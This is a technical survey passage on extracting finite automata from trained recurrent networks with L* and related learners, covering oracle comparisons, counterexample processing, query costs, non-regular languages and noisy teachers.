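The random-W method does not try every middle word, so the proof above does not apply to it. As Muškardin notes, the usual PAC guarantee for a fixed distribution does not follow either, because the test words depend on the hypothesis, which changes during learning. For networks, the W-method is therefore mainly a source of ideas about where to look for counterexamples, and only experiments can show how well those ideas work.

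### Testing networks trained on the Tomita languages

In 2022, Muškardin, Aichernig and colleagues compared this kind of testing with the refinement oracle and the PAC test in *Learning Finite State Models from Recurrent Neural Networks*. Muškardin's thesis gives the results in detail, reporting one representative run per experiment, not an average. The networks were LSTMs and GRUs. Those in the comparison below had two layers of 50 hidden values and classified all their training and validation words correctly. The learner was always L*, with a 500-second limit, and the refinement oracle used the original code of Weiss and colleagues.

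The table shows how many counterexamples each oracle found and how many states the final automaton had. The second column gives the size of the minimal DFA for Weiss and colleagues' version of the intended language.

| Tomita language | States needed | Refinement: counterexamples / states | PAC test: counterexamples / states | Model-guided tests: counterexamples / states |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 1 / 2 | 4 / 25 | 11 / 46 |
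| 2 | 3 | 2 / 3 | 3 / 8 | 11 / 44 |
| 3 | 5 | 3 / 5 | 3 / 5 | 85 / 3,945 |
| 4 | 4 | 1 / 4 | 1 / 4 | 1 / 4 |
| 5 | 4 | 3 / 5 | 6 / 32 | 115 / 4,953 |
| 6 | 3 | 67 / 11,975 | 6 / 318 | 121 / 15,084 |
| 7 | 5 | 1 / 2 | 1 / 5 | 7 / 33 |

Model-guided testing produced the largest automaton for every language except the fourth, where all three methods found four states. Since L* never adds a spurious state, these sizes are lower bounds on the number of states needed to describe each network's language exactly. For the network trained on the third language, that number is at least 3,945, although the training language itself needs only five states and the network made no mistakes on its validation words.

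Based on the state count, the W-method would have needed a k of at least 3,940, and so more than 2³⁹⁴⁰ words, to guarantee finding a difference between the five-state automaton and this network. The model-guided tests found counterexamples, although they were not guaranteed to.

Muškardin uses the hypothesis's number of states as a measure of accuracy. This number counts the different classes of words the learner has found, but a larger hypothesis does not necessarily agree with the network on more words. He acknowledges that size alone is not an ideal measure, so he also tests whether one method can refute automata that another has accepted.

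A separate experiment on the third Tomita language tracks learning query by query. The table gives the number of test words needed to find a counterexample to each hypothesis.

| Equivalence query | PAC test: states | PAC test: words needed | Random-W: states | Random-W: words needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 10 | 1 | 4 |
| 2 | 4 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| 3 | 5 | 33,929 | 5 | 1,428 |
| 4 | 21 | 20,143 | 26 | 11 |
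| 5 | 25 | 30,111 | 39 | 124 |
| 6 | 46 | none found | 257 | 12 |

At the third query, both learners had the five-state DFA for the intended language, so any further counterexample had to be a word the network misclassified. Random-W found one after testing about 1/24 as many words as uniform sampling. After that, it needed at most 124 words for each counterexample, and its hypothesis had grown to 431 states by the tenth query. Muškardin attributes the speed-up to this growth. Once L* has learned states that reflect the network's errors, random-W can start new tests from them, while uniform sampling always starts from the empty word.

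The five-state automaton may still have been approximately correct in the PAC sense. Muškardin gives ε = 0.001 and δ = 0.01 as the settings for the PAC test on balanced parentheses. With these settings, the third query would stop after 6,685 words, but the sampler needed about five times as many to find the first error.

### Testing networks trained on balanced parentheses

The second experiment used balanced parentheses with the letters a to z. The training words came from a regular version of the language with limited nesting. The refinement oracle found two counterexamples, `))` and `(())`, in half a second, then accepted the hypothesis. Random-W refuted the accepted automaton with words such as `((ik()fa))`, taking between 0.4 and 4.8 seconds for each of the six listed counterexamples. The transition-focus oracle took at most 0.03 seconds for each of its six counterexamples.

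The PAC test also found two counterexamples, the second after 2,163 words, before it accepted an automaton. Random-W then took 15 to 354 words to find each further counterexample, about 166 on average, while the transition-focus oracle took 1 to 14.

The word `((ik()fa))` shows why the structure of the hypothesis helps. The prefix `((` leads to a state with two open parentheses and the suffix `))` closes them, so the random middle part needs only one matched pair to reach a depth of three. A uniform sampler has to produce all six parentheses in a suitable order by chance.

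Of the 24 counterexamples that Muškardin lists for the two model-guided oracles, 23 are balanced words nested at least three deep. If the accepted automata handled only two levels, the network would be right about these words and the automata wrong. Muškardin writes that the counterexamples in these experiments are often errors of the network, but most of those listed may instead be errors of the automata. The tables don't include the network's outputs, so they can't confirm either explanation. In both cases, each word shows that an automaton accepted by another oracle differs from the network.

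### The case for refinement

On the third Tomita language, the refinement oracle stopped at the intended five-state automaton, which the network contradicts only on rare words. This automaton shows the rule the network usually follows more clearly than one with 3,945 states. On the sixth language, the oracle also found more of the network's deviations than the PAC test did, with 67 counterexamples against 6.

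Its performance varies widely between networks. On the parentheses networks of Weiss and colleagues it reached a depth of eight, while on Muškardin's it stopped after two counterexamples. On the seventh Tomita language, it accepted a two-state automaton when the intended language needs five states, so it missed even the rule the network had been trained to follow.

Longer words may be part of the explanation. In their work on hidden states, Muškardin and colleagues cite Zeng and Smyth's observation that clusters of hidden states become unstable as words get longer. This would matter for an oracle that explores short words first.

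Model-guided tests, like a PAC test, can be a final check on an automaton that the refinement oracle has accepted, as they were in the parentheses experiment.

### The TAYSIR competition

In the 2023 TAYSIR competition, participants had to extract simple models that reproduced the outputs of trained recurrent networks and transformers, without being told what languages the networks had learned. Forty teams registered and seven submitted solutions. Muškardin, Tappler and Aichernig (2023), in *Testing-based Black-box Extraction of Simple Models from RNNs and Transformers*, report that their entry won. They used model-guided testing with L* and with KV, a learner by Kearns and Vazirani that usually adds one state per counterexample, which makes it easier to limit the automaton's size.

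One track had eleven networks that accept or reject words. The error rates below come from test words that the participants had not seen.

| Network | States or limit on learning | Error |
|---|---|---|
| 2, 3, 4, 5, 7 | 8, 9, 5, 5 and 2 states | 0% for network 2; not given for the others |
| 6 | 18 states | 0.0002% |
| 1 | 200 states | 0.12% |
| 1, larger automaton | 7,708 states | 0.075% |
| 9, 10, 11 | 200, 1,500 and 500 rounds of KV | 0.007%, 0.014%, 0.007% |
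| 8 | stopped at various points | no improvement |

For network 2, the eight-state automaton made no mistakes on the test words, but stronger testing produced an automaton with ten states. Since none of these states can be spurious, the smaller automaton did not describe the network exactly. Strong testing also found many counterexamples to the 18-state automaton for network 6, and the hypothesis grew substantially. For network 1, an automaton almost 39 times as large reduced the error by less than half.

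The other track had ten networks that output numbers between 0 and 1 instead of accepting or rejecting words. Muškardin and his coauthors sorted the networks' outputs on the validation words, divided them into 10 to 200 intervals with equal numbers of outputs, and treated each interval as one label. L* or KV then learned a Moore machine whose states carried these labels. For each word, the machine predicted the mean output of the interval labeling the state it reached. The machines had between 55 and 1,412 states, and all had a mean squared error below 10⁻⁶.

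## How counterexamples are processed and how many queries they cost

After each counterexample, the learner makes more membership queries before it can propose its next hypothesis, and the number depends on how it processes the counterexample. Angluin's L* adds every prefix of the counterexample to the table, so a counterexample of length m adds up to m new words to S, together with their extensions by every symbol of the alphabet. Most of these rows are usually unnecessary.

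### Finding one useful suffix

Ronald Rivest and Robert Schapire found a method that needs fewer queries. In 1993, they showed that a single suffix of the counterexample is enough for L* to make progress (Isberner and Steffen, 2014, *An Abstract Framework for Counterexample Analysis in Active Automata Learning*). A binary search finds this suffix with about log₂ m membership queries, where m is the length of the counterexample.

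In this version of L*, S contains exactly one word for each state of the hypothesis, called the state's access word. Let w be a counterexample of length m. For each i from 0 to m, let xᵢ be the access word of the state the hypothesis reaches after the first i symbols of w, followed by the remaining m − i symbols of w. Then x₀ is w itself, because the access word of the initial state is the empty word, and xₘ is the access word of the state the hypothesis reaches after reading all of w.

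The network must classify x₀ and xₘ differently. Its label for xₘ is the table entry that made the final state accepting or rejecting, so it matches the hypothesis's label for w. Since w is a counterexample, the network gives w, which is x₀, the opposite label. The network must therefore classify some two neighbouring words between x₀ and xₘ, xᵢ and xᵢ₊₁, differently.

Let s and t be the access words after i and i + 1 symbols, a the symbol between them, and e the rest of w. Then xᵢ = sae and xᵢ₊₁ = te, so e separates sa from t. The hypothesis had treated sa and t as one state because their rows were the same, but the rows differ once the learner adds e to E. Among the access words, only t had the same row as sa, so now none does, and sa becomes the access word of a new state.

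The argument requires only that the network always classify a given word the same way, so it holds whether or not the network's language is regular. Every counterexample therefore yields at least one new state, even if the learner can never finish.

The learner can use binary search instead of testing every word xᵢ. The verdicts at both ends are already known, so it tests the middle word and continues with the half whose ends differ. This works even if the verdict changes several times between the ends.

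Suppose L* is learning `(10)*`, its first hypothesis accepts only the empty word, and it receives the counterexample 1010. The access words are the empty word for Start and 0 for Reject.

| i | Access word | Rest of 1010 | xᵢ | Network's verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | empty word | 1010 | 1010 | accept |
| 1 | 0 | 010 | 0010 | reject |
| 2 | 0 | 10 | 010 | reject |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 00 | reject |
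| 4 | 0 | empty | 0 | reject |

The binary search tests x₂ and then x₁, and finds the change between x₀ and x₁. The learner adds the suffix 010, which separates 1 from 0, and obtains the correct three-state automaton from a table with 7 rows and 14 cells. Adding all prefixes of 1010 instead produces the same automaton, but the table has 13 rows and 26 cells.

### Complications of the single suffix

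In Angluin's table, E contains every suffix of its members, so the hypothesis agrees with all the entries. Rivest and Schapire's method may add 010 to E without adding 10 or 0. The new hypothesis can then misclassify a word in its own table, including the counterexample the learner has just processed.

In that case, the learner can process the same word again. Garat, da Silva and Iturbide (2024), in *Analysis, Evaluation and Improvement of Active Regular Inference Algorithms*, give an example with a four-state automaton that accepts a word if its number of 1s leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 4. Their learner starts with one state, and the single counterexample 1101 is enough for it to find the other three. The run they describe has four equivalence queries, but only the first and last are necessary. They therefore changed their program to reuse a counterexample until the hypothesis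 classifies it correctly.

The refinement oracle of Weiss and colleagues is stricter because it requires a minimal hypothesis. If the hypothesis contradicts its own table, two of its states may be equivalent, meaning that no suffix separates them. The learner can prevent this by treating every contradicted entry as a counterexample before it makes an equivalence query. Once the hypothesis agrees with the whole table, any two of its states have a separating suffix in E.

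Isberner and Steffen warn that the binary search is tricky to implement and that its correctness has sometimes been disputed. The OCaml package *lstar-rocq*, developed with the proof assistant Rocq, uses one general implementation of the search for L* and two of the newer learners described below.

### Counting the queries

Let n be the number of states in the minimal DFA for the network's language, k the number of symbols in the alphabet and m the length of the longest counterexample. The table has k|S| + 1 rows, where |S| is the number of words in S, because every row label except the empty word extends a word in S by one symbol. Either method uses at most n columns and n − 1 counterexamples.

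If the learner adds all prefixes, S can grow to n + m(n − 1) words, so the number of cells is of the order of kmn². With one suffix per counterexample, S never has more than n words. The table then needs about kn² queries and the binary searches another n log m. For a language with 50 states and nine symbols, the upper limits are:

| Method | Counterexamples of 10 symbols | Counterexamples of 57 symbols |
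|---|---|---|
| All prefixes | 243,050 | 1,279,400 |
| One suffix, including the searches | 22,746 | 22,844 |

Actual runs usually need fewer queries than these worst cases, but the table shows how differently the methods depend on m.

Long counterexamples can take a lot of computing time even when they add few queries, because a network reads a word symbol by symbol. A suffix from a counterexample of length m can have up to m − 1 symbols, and the learner appends it to every row. For a learner that uses the binary search, Garat and colleagues give a worst case on the order of kn²m + nm log m symbols.

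### Classification trees

With a table, the learner tests every row with every suffix, although a few suffixes are often enough to identify a word's state. Michael Kearns and Umesh Vazirani replaced the table with a classification tree, also called a discrimination tree. Each inner node holds a suffix and each leaf holds an access word. To find a word's leaf, the learner starts at the root, appends the suffix there to the word and queries the network on the result. It follows one branch if the network accepts and the other if the network rejects, then repeats this at each node until it reaches a leaf.

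For `(10)*`, the root holds the empty suffix. Accepted words go to the leaf for Start. Rejected words go to a second node with the suffix 0, which separates Just read 1 from Dead. The learner places the word 10 with one query, while a table would also need a query for 100.

The saving grows with the number of states. In the example with 50 states and nine symbols, the complete table has 451 rows and 50 columns, or 22,550 cells. A balanced tree with 50 leaves places each of the 451 words with at most six queries, or about 2,700 in total. But if the tree is a long chain, some words take 49 queries, and the worst-case total is of the same order as for a table.

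Kearns and Vazirani originally processed counterexamples with a method that is slower than binary search. It places the counterexample's prefixes in the tree one after another until one lands in a leaf that differs from the state the hypothesis reaches on that prefix. Falk Howar's Observation Pack algorithm combines the tree with Rivest and Schapire's binary search.

### Shorter suffixes with TTT

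Even with a tree, a long counterexample can leave a long suffix in a node near the root, where the learner will use it repeatedly. TTT (Isberner, Howar and Steffen, 2014) replaces such suffixes with shorter ones. It looks for a symbol that leads from the two states the long suffix separates to two states that an existing suffix already separates. That symbol followed by the existing suffix then replaces the long one.

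In the example above, the counterexample 1010 produced the suffix 010, which separates 1 from 0. Appending 0 to these two words gives 10, which the network accepts, and 00, which it rejects. The empty suffix therefore already separates 10 from 00, so TTT can replace 010 with 0. This makes later queries shorter, and the length of the suffixes no longer depends on the length of the counterexample.

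### Reusing every answer with L#

*A New Approach for Active Automata Learning Based on Apartness* (Vaandrager, Garhewal and colleagues, 2021) presents L#, an algorithm that stores all the words it has asked about in an observation tree instead of the table or the classification tree. Words with a common beginning share a path in the observation tree. Two nodes are apart if the tree already records different outputs for the same suffix read from each node.

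*State Matching and Multiple References in Adaptive Active Automata Learning* (2024) summarises how the learner builds a hypothesis from this tree. The learner maintains a basis of nodes known to represent different states. The nodes one symbol beyond the basis form the frontier. If a frontier node is apart from every basis node, it represents a new state and joins the basis. If it is apart from all but one, the learner identifies it with that one. Once the learner has identified all frontier nodes and every basis node has a successor for every symbol, it folds the tree into a hypothesis.

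L# therefore avoids querying for evidence it already has. It was designed for machines that produce an output after every symbol, and a recurrent acceptor can do the same if the classifier runs at each step. Running such a network on the counterexample 1010 also shows that it accepts 10. The queries used to build the first hypothesis showed that the network rejects 00, so 1 and 0 must lead to different states, and the learner finds the third state of `(10)*` without another query.

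Vaandrager and colleagues show that L# has the same asymptotic query and symbol complexity as the best existing learners. Its advantage in practice depends on how many separating suffixes the tree contains.

### A counterexample with 57 symbols

Weiss and colleagues describe a run in which one long counterexample stalled L*. They had trained a GRU as a language model on Dyck-3, the language of correctly nested words with three kinds of brackets. The letters a, b and c could appear anywhere, so the alphabet had nine symbols. They used a probability threshold to turn the model into an acceptor. The equivalence oracle sampled words of up to 100 symbols from the model's next-symbol probabilities.

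The oracle took less than a second to find a counterexample with 57 symbols and brackets nested up to four deep. L* then ran until the 400-second limit without producing a second hypothesis.

Weiss and colleagues offer two explanations. The first is that the running time of L* grows with the length of its counterexamples. The second, which they think may matter more, is that the long counterexample may have led L* to many places where the network deviates from Dyck-3, which would have forced it to build a large automaton very early.

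The number of queries depends on how the program processed the counterexample. Adding all its prefixes would put up to 57 new words into S and create up to 57 × 9 = 513 new rows, while a binary search would need six queries and add one column. The L* pseudocode in the appendix to the 2018 paper by Weiss and colleagues, adapted from Alur and colleagues (2005), adds one suffix per counterexample and no prefixes.

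However, that pseudocode is very unlikely to have stalled at this point. At the first equivalence query, E contains only the empty word, so after one counterexample the table has two columns. Two columns allow at most four different rows, so S needs at most four words and the table at most 37 rows. Filling the table would take about 74 queries to the network, which should need far less than 400 seconds. The program used for the Dyck-3 run therefore probably handled counterexamples differently, most likely by adding their prefixes as Angluin does. The text of the appendix also calls for a consistency check, which is unnecessary if every word in S has a different row.

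If L* did add the prefixes, both explanations are plausible and hard to separate. In Dyck-3 itself, two prefixes of correct words are equivalent if they leave the same brackets open, so the prefixes of the 57-symbol word, including the empty one, fall into only 15 classes. If the network had learned the language perfectly, many words in S would therefore have the same row, as `{` and `{c` would. If the network treats two such words differently on some continuation that L* tries, L* has to add a suffix and fill a column with more than 500 cells. This can happen many times before the next equivalence query. A longer counterexample thus enlarges the table and also gives L* more pairs of prefixes that can reveal the network's irregularities.

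Processing the same counterexample with a binary search would help separate the effect of its length on the automaton's size from the effect of the network's behaviour. The number of rows would no longer depend on that length, so a large automaton would have to come from the network's behaviour.

### What a limit of ten symbols changed

For a second run, Weiss and colleagues limited the sampled words to ten symbols and kept the other settings. L* produced 23 hypotheses in 400 seconds. The first ten equivalence queries took less than a second each, and none took more than six. The oracle found the last counterexample five seconds before the time limit, too late for L* to build a 24th hypothesis.

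The limit also affected which words the oracle could draw. The network accepted 20 of the 23 counterexamples and rejected three, such as `ab(){c}[(c`. All three rejected words have exactly ten symbols and leave brackets open, so the limit probably cut them off before the model could close the brackets.

The last automaton was less tidy than those from the refinement oracle, which had reached its 24th hypothesis on the same network after 128 seconds. For instance, it accepted `]]]}`, which the network rejects. Weiss and colleagues did not know whether such irregularities came from missing counterexamples or from the network itself, but their initial checks pointed to missing counterexamples, since the network classified the words correctly. Sampling from the model rarely produces words that begin with a closing bracket, even short ones.

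Short counterexamples therefore take fewer queries to process, but an oracle that draws only short words from the model can miss simple mistakes. The refinement oracle also tends to find short counterexamples, but it doesn't restrict the source of the words in this way. On the Dyck-3 network, it refuted the first hypothesis with the two-symbol word `()`.

An oracle can also shorten a long counterexample before passing it to the learner. A recurrent acceptor can output accept or reject after every symbol, so one pass over the word finds the first prefix on which the network and the hypothesis disagree. That prefix is also a counterexample and may be much shorter than the whole word.

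### Caches and batches

When a membership query is a forward pass, the number of queries is only a rough guide to the time they take. A cache avoids some passes because different cells of a table can refer to the same word. In the first complete run on `(10)*`, the final table had 18 cells but only 14 different words. *Active Automata Learning with Adaptive Distinguishing Sequences* (2019) describes a cache that records every query and answer in an observation tree, which can be searched without new queries to the system.

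With a recurrent network, the learner can store each row's hidden state as well as its verdicts. After the network reads the row's word, the hidden state contains everything about that word that will affect later verdicts. To fill a new column, the learner starts from the stored states and runs the network only on the new suffix. Storing the hidden state of a two-layer GRU with 50 hidden values per layer takes just 100 numbers per row.

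The cells of a column are also independent, so the network can process them as a batch. If a table has 451 rows and the new suffix has 20 symbols, the network needs 20 batched steps instead of 451 separate passes. A classification tree is harder to batch because the next query about a word depends on the previous answer. The learner can still process different words together as they move down the tree.

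Batching weakens the case for binary search. For a 57-symbol counterexample, it needs six successive passes, since each answer determines the next query. A learner could instead run all 56 intermediate words in one batch and choose the last place where the verdict changes. This uses more queries but may take less time, and it gives the shortest suffix that separates two neighbouring words in the sequence.

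On parallel hardware, rounding can depend on how a program groups words into batches, so a word very close to the threshold might receive different verdicts in two passes. The proof that the verdict must change assumes that this never happens. The learner therefore needs a cache that keeps the first verdict on each word, which makes the assumption hold for all words it has already asked about.

Caching and batching do not reduce the number of states L* has to find, so the table will still become very large if the network's irregularities require thousands of states.

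### Newer learners on recurrent networks

At least one of the newer learners, Kearns and Vazirani's algorithm, has been used on trained networks. The winning entry to the TAYSIR competition used it alongside L*, but the results do not show how much difference it makes to replace L*'s table with a tree.

Garat and colleagues, who also took part in TAYSIR, compared L*, Kearns and Vazirani's algorithm, and Observation Pack directly, but on random DFAs. These had about 200, 500 and 1,000 states and an alphabet of two symbols. The two tree-based learners asked fewer membership queries than L*, as expected, but more equivalence queries. On the largest automata, L* took about 4 seconds, while the other two each took more than 800 seconds.

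When Garat and colleagues profiled Observation Pack on an automaton with about 500 states, equivalence queries took 251 of the 252 seconds. Their oracle compared two automata by breadth-first search, so the result may not carry over to networks, where running times are different. On the badly trained networks of Weiss and colleagues, for example, an equivalence query took less than 1.5 seconds on average, while enlarging the table could take minutes. A learner that asks fewer membership queries would save more time there.

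Weiss and colleagues suggested using TTT to speed up their method but did not try it. No one seems to have published a comparison of TTT or L# with L* on trained recurrent networks.

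## When the learning does not end

A faster learner still has to find every state required to recognize the network's language. If the language is regular and its minimal DFA has n states, L* reaches the correct automaton after at most n − 1 counterexamples, provided that the oracle keeps finding them.

On some networks the hypotheses keep growing. Weiss and colleagues mention automata with more than 30,000 states, so they limit the time or the size and return the last hypothesis when learning reaches the limit. If the growth never stops, the network's language may have no DFA. Alternatively, the network may follow a small automaton with scattered exceptions, each of which adds states to the hypothesis.

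### Languages that no DFA describes

The language of words aⁿbⁿ (n a's followed by n b's) is simple but not regular. The suffix bⁱ distinguishes aⁱ from every other run of a's, so each number of a's needs its own state. If a network has learned to count without limit, a perfect oracle can refute every hypothesis, and the learning never ends. A real oracle may still accept a hypothesis, but only because it failed to find a counterexample.

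Weiss and colleagues trained a two-layer LSTM with 50 hidden values per layer as a language model on 5,000 words of the form aⁿbⁿ, averaging 50 symbols in length. They turned it into an acceptor with a threshold of 0.1 and ran L* with the refinement oracle for 400 seconds. The hypotheses were correct up to larger and larger values of n, reaching n = 20 when the time ran out.

An automaton for this language up to n = k needs 2k + 2 states, or only 42 for k = 20: one for each number of a's from 0 to k, one for each number of b's still missing from k − 1 down to 0, and a dead state. Yet the last three hypotheses took 46, 54 and 63 seconds to build, and L* had spent another 53 seconds on the next one when it reached the limit. These four steps used more than half of the total time, while the oracle found each counterexample in under five seconds. A more efficient learner would have reached a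 higher n but would not have finished either.

The run does not show whether the network stops counting at 30, at 300 or never. It had probably learned to count beyond 20, since the average training word had 25 a's. The regular growth of the hypotheses is still informative, and Weiss and colleagues mention later work by Yellin and Weiss that infers grammars from such sequences of hypotheses.

### The objection from finite precision

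Strictly speaking, every network run on a computer has a regular language, because finite precision limits it to finitely many hidden states. A two-layer GRU with 50 units per layer passes 100 values from one step to the next. Stored as 32-bit numbers, these take up 3,200 bits, so the network has at most 2³²⁰⁰ hidden states, or about 10⁹⁶³. L* with a perfect oracle would therefore always end.

The argument is correct, but the bound is useless in practice. It relies on a network with finitely many hidden states eventually repeating one, which would take far more words than anyone can run. Weiss and colleagues consider the chance that two explored words lead to exactly the same vector negligible.

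Even a more realistic limit is too high for the learner to reach. Suppose an LSTM counts a's by adding 1 to a single memory value. With 32-bit floating-point numbers, the count stops increasing at 2²⁴, or about 16.8 million, because rounding cancels each further addition. The language is then regular, but its minimal DFA has about 33.6 million states. A learner that reaches 42 states in 400 seconds cannot distinguish this language from a non-regular one.

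### A small automaton with scattered exceptions

Suppose a network has learned `(10)*` except that it also accepts 0110. A DFA for its language must keep track of whether the input so far is a prefix of 0110. Each of the five prefixes (the empty word, 0, 01, 011 and 0110) needs its own state, since each has a different set of accepted continuations. All other words still need the three original states, so the total rises from three to eight.

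A single exception of length m to this language adds m + 1 states, so one misclassified word of 50 symbols raises the number of states from 3 to 54. Exceptions that begin or end alike can share states, but a hundred unrelated ones of that length may need several thousand. Those hundred exceptions would have almost no effect on agreement, because there are 2⁵⁰ binary words of length 50. Such exceptions may be why the network that Muškardin tested on the third Tomita language needed at least 3,945 states.

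The learner can come across such exceptions while processing an ordinary counterexample. On the Dyck-3 network of Weiss and colleagues, the 24th hypothesis had 26 states and handled many nestings of up to three levels. The oracle refuted it with `[([])]`, a correctly nested word that the network accepted. While filling the table, L* then found that a neutral letter inside the brackets could change the network's later classifications, and the next hypothesis had 47 states. It took 68 seconds to build, compared with less than ten for each earlier hypothesis and between 15 and 35 for each later one.

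### Badly trained networks under a time limit

To test whether more time helps, Weiss and colleagues generated ten random DFAs, each with ten states and an alphabet of ten letters. They trained four networks on each DFA: an LSTM and a GRU with 50 hidden values per layer, and one of each with 100. The training routine was too weak for these languages, and average test accuracy was between 74 and 79 percent. They then ran a fresh extraction on each network for each time limit of 50, 100, 200, 500 and 1,000 seconds, 200 runs in all.

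The table compares the shortest and longest limits. Each row is an average over ten networks, and agreement is measured on each network's training words.

| Network | Test accuracy | States after 50 s | States after 1,000 s | Agreement after 50 s | Agreement after 1,000 s |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM, 50 | 0.74 | 116 | 810 | 0.85 | 0.90 |
| LSTM, 100 | 0.78 | 113 | 728 | 0.77 | 0.83 |
| GRU, 50 | 0.75 | 132 | 830 | 0.86 | 0.90 |
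| GRU, 100 | 0.79 | 141 | 780 | 0.77 | 0.82 |

Learning for twenty times as long produced automata with about six or seven times as many states, but agreement rose by only four to six points. On random words of length 1,000, it rose by three to five points.

A network's test accuracy is also its agreement with the ten-state automaton for the intended language, so it is a useful baseline for the extracted automata. For the networks with 100 hidden values, the automata extracted in 50 seconds had more than 110 states and described the network no better than the ten-state automaton. The comparison is rough because the two agreement figures were measured on different words. For the smaller networks, the extracted automata were clearly better than the ten-state automaton from the start.

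Filling the table took almost all the time. Equivalence queries averaged less than 1.5 seconds, but every run with the 1,000-second limit spent at least 314 seconds building a single hypothesis. The longer limit allowed only about three more counterexamples per run, and each led to more than 200 new states on average. With ten letters, a table for 800 states has at least 8,001 rows, and every new suffix adds an entry to fill in each row.

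Weiss and colleagues call for a more efficient L* or an approximation of it, but a faster learner might produce a larger automaton that is hardly more accurate. On the smaller LSTMs, almost 700 additional states improved agreement by five points.

### Learning from a noisy teacher

A user who cares more about the underlying rule than its exceptions might hope that L* ignores the exceptions. Ye, Khmelnitsky and colleagues (2024) tested this with artificial teachers in _Analyzing Robustness of Angluin's L* Algorithm in Presence of Noise_. They took a random DFA, the clean automaton, and disturbed its verdicts to create a noisy teacher. They then learned an automaton from this teacher and checked whether it was closer to the clean automaton than the teacher was.

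Distance here means the probability of disagreement on a random word. The random words averaged 99 symbols in length, and Ye and colleagues estimated each distance to within 0.05 percentage points, which takes a sample of about 15 million words. Their measure of success, the information gain, is the teacher's distance from the clean automaton divided by the learned automaton's distance from it. A gain above 1 means learning has removed some of the noise.

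The clean automata had between 20 and 60 states in most of the experiments. The learner was Kearns and Vazirani's algorithm with a PAC test as the oracle. Its hypotheses seldom passed the test, so most runs continued to a limit of 250 rounds, with one counterexample per round.

In the first experiment, the teacher reversed its answer for each word with a small probability and repeated the result whenever the learner queried that word again.

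| Reversed verdicts | Distance of the learned automaton from the clean one | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 12.6% | 0.07 |
| 0.5% | 4.4% | 0.11 |
| 0.25% | 0.33% | 0.75 |
| 0.15% | 0.03% | 5.5 |
| 0.1% | 0.006% | 15.8 |

With one wrong verdict in a thousand, the learned automaton was almost identical to the clean one, but with one in a hundred it was wrong more than twelve times as often as its teacher. This is probably because a single wrong answer can send a transition to the wrong state, which affects every word that uses the transition. In an automaton with 40 states and ten letters, roughly one in five words of 99 symbols passes through any given transition. The oracle easily finds such mistakes, so the learner can correct them if there are only a few, but with more noise the corrections introduce new ones.

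In the second experiment, the teacher changed letters of the word at random before classifying it. The result was similar, with a threshold somewhere between 0.1 and 0.5 percent of verdicts changed. Below the threshold the average gain was 4 or more, and above it 0.3 or less.

The third kind of noise followed a rule. Each letter changed a counter by a fixed value, and the teacher also accepted any word that left the counter at zero or below. Learning did not help at any level of noise. The average gain stayed between 0.48 and 0.72, even when the teacher differed from the clean automaton on only 0.025 percent of words. The learned automaton was closer to the teacher than to the clean automaton, so it had partly learned the noise.

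The last experiment imitated a protocol in which nothing can succeed after a certain forbidden prefix. The clean automaton rejected all words with this prefix, while the teacher accepted each with probability one half. On average, the teacher is then as far from the clean automaton as from one that accepts all these words. The learned automata were slightly closer to the clean one, by a ratio of about 1.2 to 1.3.

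Ye and colleagues conclude that the learner handles unstructured noise well, and they support this with a theorem. If a teacher reverses each answer independently with a fixed probability p between 0 and 1, then with probability 1 no program can list the words the teacher accepts. For any fixed language, the probability that the noisy answers match it on the first n words in some fixed order is at most max(p, 1 − p)ⁿ. This goes to zero as n grows, so the noisy language has probability zero of being that language. Programs can list only countably many languages, and a countable union of events with probability zero also has probability zero.

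The theorem also shows how much this noise differs from a network's errors. A network computes its outputs, so a program can list the words the network accepts. The network's weights determine its errors, and words with similar hidden states are likely to share those errors. In this respect the errors resemble the noise from the counter, which learning failed to remove. They might still appear random enough for learning to remove them, but Ye and colleagues did not test trained networks and leave this for future work.

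Even when noise removal succeeds, it is a drawback for someone who wants to know what the network does. With 0.1 percent of verdicts reversed, the learned automaton agreed with its teacher on about 99.9 percent of words, but the words on which they disagreed included nearly all of those where the teacher differed from the clean automaton.

### When training produces finitely many states

Whether L* finishes learning depends on what happened when the network was trained. Van Rossem and Saxe (2025) studied this in *Algorithm Development in Neural Networks* with Parity, the language of binary words with an odd number of 1s, which an automaton with two states can recognize. They trained a recurrent network with 100 units on all words of up to ten symbols. It then gave correct outputs in tests on words of up to 10,000 symbols.

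After each pass through the training data, an automaton was extracted by treating hidden states less than a small distance ε apart as the same state. The number of states first grew until the automaton was a complete tree, with a separate state for each training word. When the training error approached zero, states began to merge. Once enough had merged for the automaton to become finite, the error on long words dropped suddenly and at the same time for every length.

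Their explanation is that the network's outputs vary continuously with its hidden state. If two hidden states should lead to the same outputs on every continuation, and one of them already does, then gradient descent can reduce the error of the other by moving it closer. In a simplified model of two nearby states, they derive two conditions for a merger. The training data must require the same outputs for both states on every continuation, and

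C < N · G^(r − m).

Here N is the number of continuations in the training data, r is the length of the shortest one, and m is the length of the shorter of the two prefixes. G, which is below 1, is the factor by which each step shrinks distances between hidden states at the start of training, and smaller initial weights make it smaller. C is an unknown constant that depends on the architecture. Mergers therefore require long prefixes, enough data and small initial weights.

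The experiments matched this prediction. All 103,460 pairs of states that merged had the same required outputs on every continuation. Accuracy on words of length 100 jumped from 50 percent, the same as guessing, to 100 percent as the amount of data increased or the initial weights decreased.

The networks on both sides of this boundary had fitted their training data, so a user cannot tell from perfect training accuracy whether L* will finish. van Rossem and Saxe did not run L*, but their results suggest how it would behave in each case. After the mergers, the automaton still had redundant states, because many pairs that could have merged did not. These extra states would not slow L* down, since no suffix separates the states in such a pair. Without the mergers, the network has only a tree that fits the training words, and there is no reason to expect its outputs on longer words to match those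 of a small automaton.

van Rossem and Saxe found similar results on random regular tasks and with a different activation function. Their model covers only pairs of nearby states and omits regularisation and noise in training, so it explains how a finite automaton can form without predicting when one will form in a larger network. Even in the successful cases, closeness within ε on the tested words is strong evidence of a finite automaton but does not prove that hidden states stay together on all longer ones.

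### Choosing when to stop

A time limit is the simplest stopping rule, but the result depends on the computer and the program. A time limit can also waste much of the run. On the email network of Weiss and colleagues, L* proposed an automaton with 134 states after 178 seconds, and the oracle refuted it within five seconds. L* then worked on its table for more than 200 seconds until the limit, without completing another hypothesis.

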